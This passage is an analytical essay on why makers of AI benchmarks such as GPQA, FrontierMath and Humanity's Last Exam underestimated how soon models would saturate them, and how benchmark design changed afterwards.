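Targeting was also visible in the same work at OpenAI. The company had paid for 800,000 human labels covering 12,000 problems, all from a single benchmark, MATH. In September 2024 OpenAI gave a rough measure of how much extra practice helped. A version of o1 with further training in programming reached a rating of 1,807 in simulated contests, compared with 1,673 for the ordinary o1 and 808 for GPT-4o. General reasoning training had therefore raised the rating more than six times as much as the specialised training. A benchmark maker could have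 concluded that targeting was a real but secondary danger, which was about right.

The record of earlier tests was also available. The MATH and MMLU results that Steinhardt's contests had tracked up to June 2023 were enough on their own to cast doubt on any claim that a new test would last for "the long term".

Each cell in the table lists the best public evidence available when the benchmark in its row was released. The evidence in the rows above it was also available by then.

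| Benchmark | Reasoning and inference compute | Tools | Contamination | Targeting | Earlier tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, October 2023 | Hex results; verifiers on school mathematics; July 2023 exchange rates | Code tool lifts GPT-4 to 84.3% on MATH | Known risk; its fixes were already online | 800,000 labels on MATH problems | MATH at 69.6%, MMLU at 86.4% |
| GPQA, November 2023 | The same; the Q\* reports came too late | Makers tested people with web search | Known risk; questions public | The same | The same |
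| FrontierMath, November 2024 | o1, eight weeks old | Python allowed from the start | New, mostly unpublished problems | o1 version trained for programming contests | MATH and GSM8K no longer separate top models |
| Humanity's Last Exam, January 2025 | o1 in the filter; o3 a month old | Rule against searchable questions | Private set | The same | GPQA at 87.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2, March 2025 | o3 at up to 88% on the first version | The same | Scoring on private puzzles | The same | First ARC-AGI nearly solved |
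| FrontierMath Tier 4, July 2025 | o3 and o4-mini on the lower tiers | Python and a known gap between setups | Some solutions withheld from OpenAI | Companies buying training tasks | FrontierMath's lower tiers giving way |

Only the reasoning column changes much from top to bottom. Its first entries are a board game and some school mathematics, and its last are products that had already beaten several hard tests. The 2023 teams' underestimates are therefore the easiest to excuse. GPQA's makers had little to explain, since their test outlasted most others.

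The underestimate for Tier 4 is the hardest to excuse. o3 had shocked Epoch AI's staff seven months before the benchmark's release, yet the organization still thought AI might not solve a few of the problems for decades. By then, it could have foreseen faster progress by assuming that the existing method would keep improving, without having to predict a new one.

### The case for excusing the makers

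This list makes foresight look easier than it was, because it contains the ideas that worked, and in 2023 they were among many others. Lee's article also covers Tree of Thoughts, in which a model explores several branching lines of reasoning. It did well on a number puzzle and a creative-writing task, but DeepSeek's recipe didn't need it. Lee called the talk around Q\* overblown, and the model Reuters had described was doing grade-school math. If a benchmark team had expected its test to be beaten sooner each time a promising paper came out, it would have concluded that no test was worth building.

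There were also serious arguments in late 2024 that progress was slowing. In November, the month FrontierMath came out, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever told reporters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, had levelled off. People took notice because Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and been a leading advocate of scaling. Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall".

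The pessimists were partly right, since ordinary models improved less than half as fast as the best models on Epoch AI's index after that. But their argument was about pre-training, and much of the same reporting described longer thinking as the companies' way around the problem. Anyone who expected FrontierMath to last because of the slowdown overlooked this. I think it was an easy mistake to make at the time, because o1 was two months old and scored under 2% on FrontierMath.

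### A wide range would have been enough

A maker could have said how uncertain the horizon was without predicting o3. FrontierMath launched with a best score under 2%, and getting from there to 80% takes a gain of at least 5.3 logits. Scores on MATH had risen 2.6 logits in one year and 0.8 in the next. At those two rates, public since mid-2023, reaching 80% would take anywhere from two years to six and a half.

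The actual figure for the lower tiers was at most 19 months, since Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected problems in June 2026, so even the fast end of this range was slightly too slow. o1's jump on the AIME had been faster still, and a maker who gave it any weight would have extended the range down to a year or less. Tao's "several years at least", by contrast, set a minimum but no maximum.

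Even a range as wide as one to six years is useful to anyone who has to fund a benchmark, because it implies that the team should start on a replacement straight away. Phan and colleagues' forecast came close with little more than this kind of reasoning.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who left OpenAI in spring 2024, also correctly predicted progress on GPQA. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the future of AI published that June, he described GPQA as the hardest benchmark that models had not yet solved, and expected them to solve it within the next generation or two. He argued that letting models think for much longer could improve them as much as a great deal of extra training. OpenAI's o1 beat the human experts on GPQA three months after the essays came out, and o3 reached 87.7% three months after that.

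It is debatable how much credit this prediction deserves. By Aschenbrenner's count the best model already scored about 60% on GPQA, so he only had to predict the rest of the rise, which is much easier than predicting that models will master a test on which they score 2%. He may also have heard things at OpenAI that outsiders had not, although he wrote that the essays drew on public information, his own ideas and gossip. He made many other confident forecasts, some of them about years that haven't arrived, so one correct prediction doesn't prove that his method works. But it does rule out the claim that nobody could have known, because his argument relied mainly on trends and published techniques.

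### Whether the makers wanted their tests to last

Makers had some reasons to stress how hard their tests were. A contributor to FrontierMath recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* that the benchmark responded directly to AI's silver-medal performance at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad, and that the first result, 2%, was "reassuring". Mathematicians who felt that way would naturally repeat the figure. Tom Adamczewski pointed out a business reason on Epoch AI's podcast, which is that the only team with an unsaturated benchmark would be in enormous demand.

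OpenAI's funding complicates this, because a company that pays for a test presumably wants to show progress on it and has little use for one that stays at zero for a decade. The arrangement drew a lot of criticism after the o3 announcement, but that criticism was about leaks. According to *Thinking Machines*, both organisations then stressed that they had a verbal agreement against training on the problems. I have found no sign that OpenAI influenced what Epoch AI said about difficulty.

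Self-promotion also explains other evidence poorly. Humanity's Last Exam has the most dramatic title, but its team published the most deflating forecast. Phan and colleagues wrote that the exam was "far from the last benchmark for AI" and was meant to give scientists and policymakers a common reference point.

Not every team's main aim was a benchmark that would last. GPQA's makers wanted questions for oversight experiments, and John Yang wanted SWE-bench to help models get better at programming. FrontierMath's makers hoped to study how scores rise with computing power, which they could do only if scores rose. Akhtar and colleagues add that the saturation of a valid benchmark is itself a result, because people can then consider the task solved. Adamczewski said he cares less about when MirrorCode will saturate than about what it shows models can do.

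Those are reasonable positions, but Adamczewski and his colleagues spoke in 2026, after several of the tests had been saturated, when it was easier to say that saturation doesn't matter. Epoch AI's staff remarked at the time on how soon o3's score had come, which suggests they did care about timing. The podcast's host also brought up the cost, which now runs to millions of dollars for some benchmarks. At that price, how long a test will last is part of deciding whether to build it.

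### What makers did differently afterwards

The biggest change was to stop designing problems to be hard for AI. In January 2026 Epoch AI released a 14-problem pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems, its collection of unsolved mathematics. Its researchers say they don't select problems for being hard for AI, and that if AI systems can solve them, "so be it". They therefore don't have to guess what a future model will find difficult.

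The contributors still estimate how hard each problem is for people. They report how many mathematicians have seriously attempted it, from 2–4 up to 50–100. They also guess how long the best-placed mathematician would have to work full time for an even chance of solving it, with answers ranging from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Many of them stressed that these guesses might be no better than noise. Most discussion of FrontierMath's original tiers lacked that caution.

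Nobody has solved these problems, so a model can't have memorised the answers and there is no answer key to get wrong. A program checks each proposed solution. For example, one problem is to find a polynomial with a particular kind of symmetry, and a computer can test any candidate quickly. But a checking program might accept something that misses the point of the problem, and some of the problems may have no solution. Epoch AI aimed for contributors to be at least 80% confident that each problem had a solution, but admits that they often felt very unsure.

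Epoch AI also gave up the percentage score. Solutions become public once someone finds them, so the team removes solved problems, and later models can't be compared on them. It also listed in advance the circumstances in which it would discount an AI solution, so that nobody could accuse it of changing its standards later. Examples include a company using a month of supercomputer time on a search, or a model finding an overlooked paper that had already solved most of the problem.

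When Epoch AI tried GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on the pilot, they could generally solve easier versions with known answers. They showed little promise on the real problems, and sometimes recognised a problem as open and gave up. That might resemble the old launch scores near zero, but by July Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) was describing highly significant contributions by AI to research mathematics. It now presents the collection partly as a denominator for AI's impressive best results, because people hear mostly about the successes and a fixed list shows how many problems of comparable interest AI has not solved.

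Choosing the problems still takes judgement. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses open problems left by Paul Erdős, picked by the mathematician who runs the website that catalogues them. Many of the Erdős problems that AI had already solved were obscure, and their solutions were simple variations on known techniques. He therefore favoured problems that had received plenty of attention over the past few decades, although AI has solved a few of the famous ones too. He also avoided pairs where solving one would immediately solve the other. Problems can still be ambiguous. One turned out to have three readings of the word "density", and an AI agent settled two of them and left the third open.

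Programs can check only some kinds of mathematics, and Epoch AI concedes that AI may be unusually good at those kinds. The alternative is to have people read whole proofs. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, a project called FirstProof does this, and limits each batch to 10 problems because the reading takes so long.

Another solution, for software benchmarks, is to make the size of the task adjustable. Adamczewski wanted a type of task whose difficulty he could raise almost without limit while keeping the same setup. When models finish the small programs in MirrorCode, its makers can add bigger ones instead of inventing a new test. But engineers have to prepare each program, and Adamczewski said he did most of that work himself and could have used three more people. The makers also have to set the starting level high enough, which proved hard with MirrorCode.

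Makers have also become quicker to publish. Adamczewski blames some of the old slowness on academic habits, in which a team shares nothing for months and then releases a polished paper. He prefers to work in small public steps, as open-source developers do. The 14-problem pilot was released this way, with more problems to follow. By Greg Burnham's rough test, a benchmark is worth starting if you spend half a day trying to get a model to do something useful and it still can't.

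Keeping questions private may do less to delay saturation than benchmark makers assume. Akhtar and colleagues found that private test sets made little difference to whether benchmarks saturated, but selection by experts did help. Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private, so I wouldn't give up on private sets because of this result. They are still the best way to detect a leak, even if they don't make a test last.

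Some evaluators now test models on real work as well as on purpose-built tests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report in which its staff tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from their own organisation. These tasks exist because someone needs them done, and new ones appear as the work changes. But they are harder to grade and harder for outsiders to repeat, which is why benchmark makers originally wanted short answers and automatic marking.
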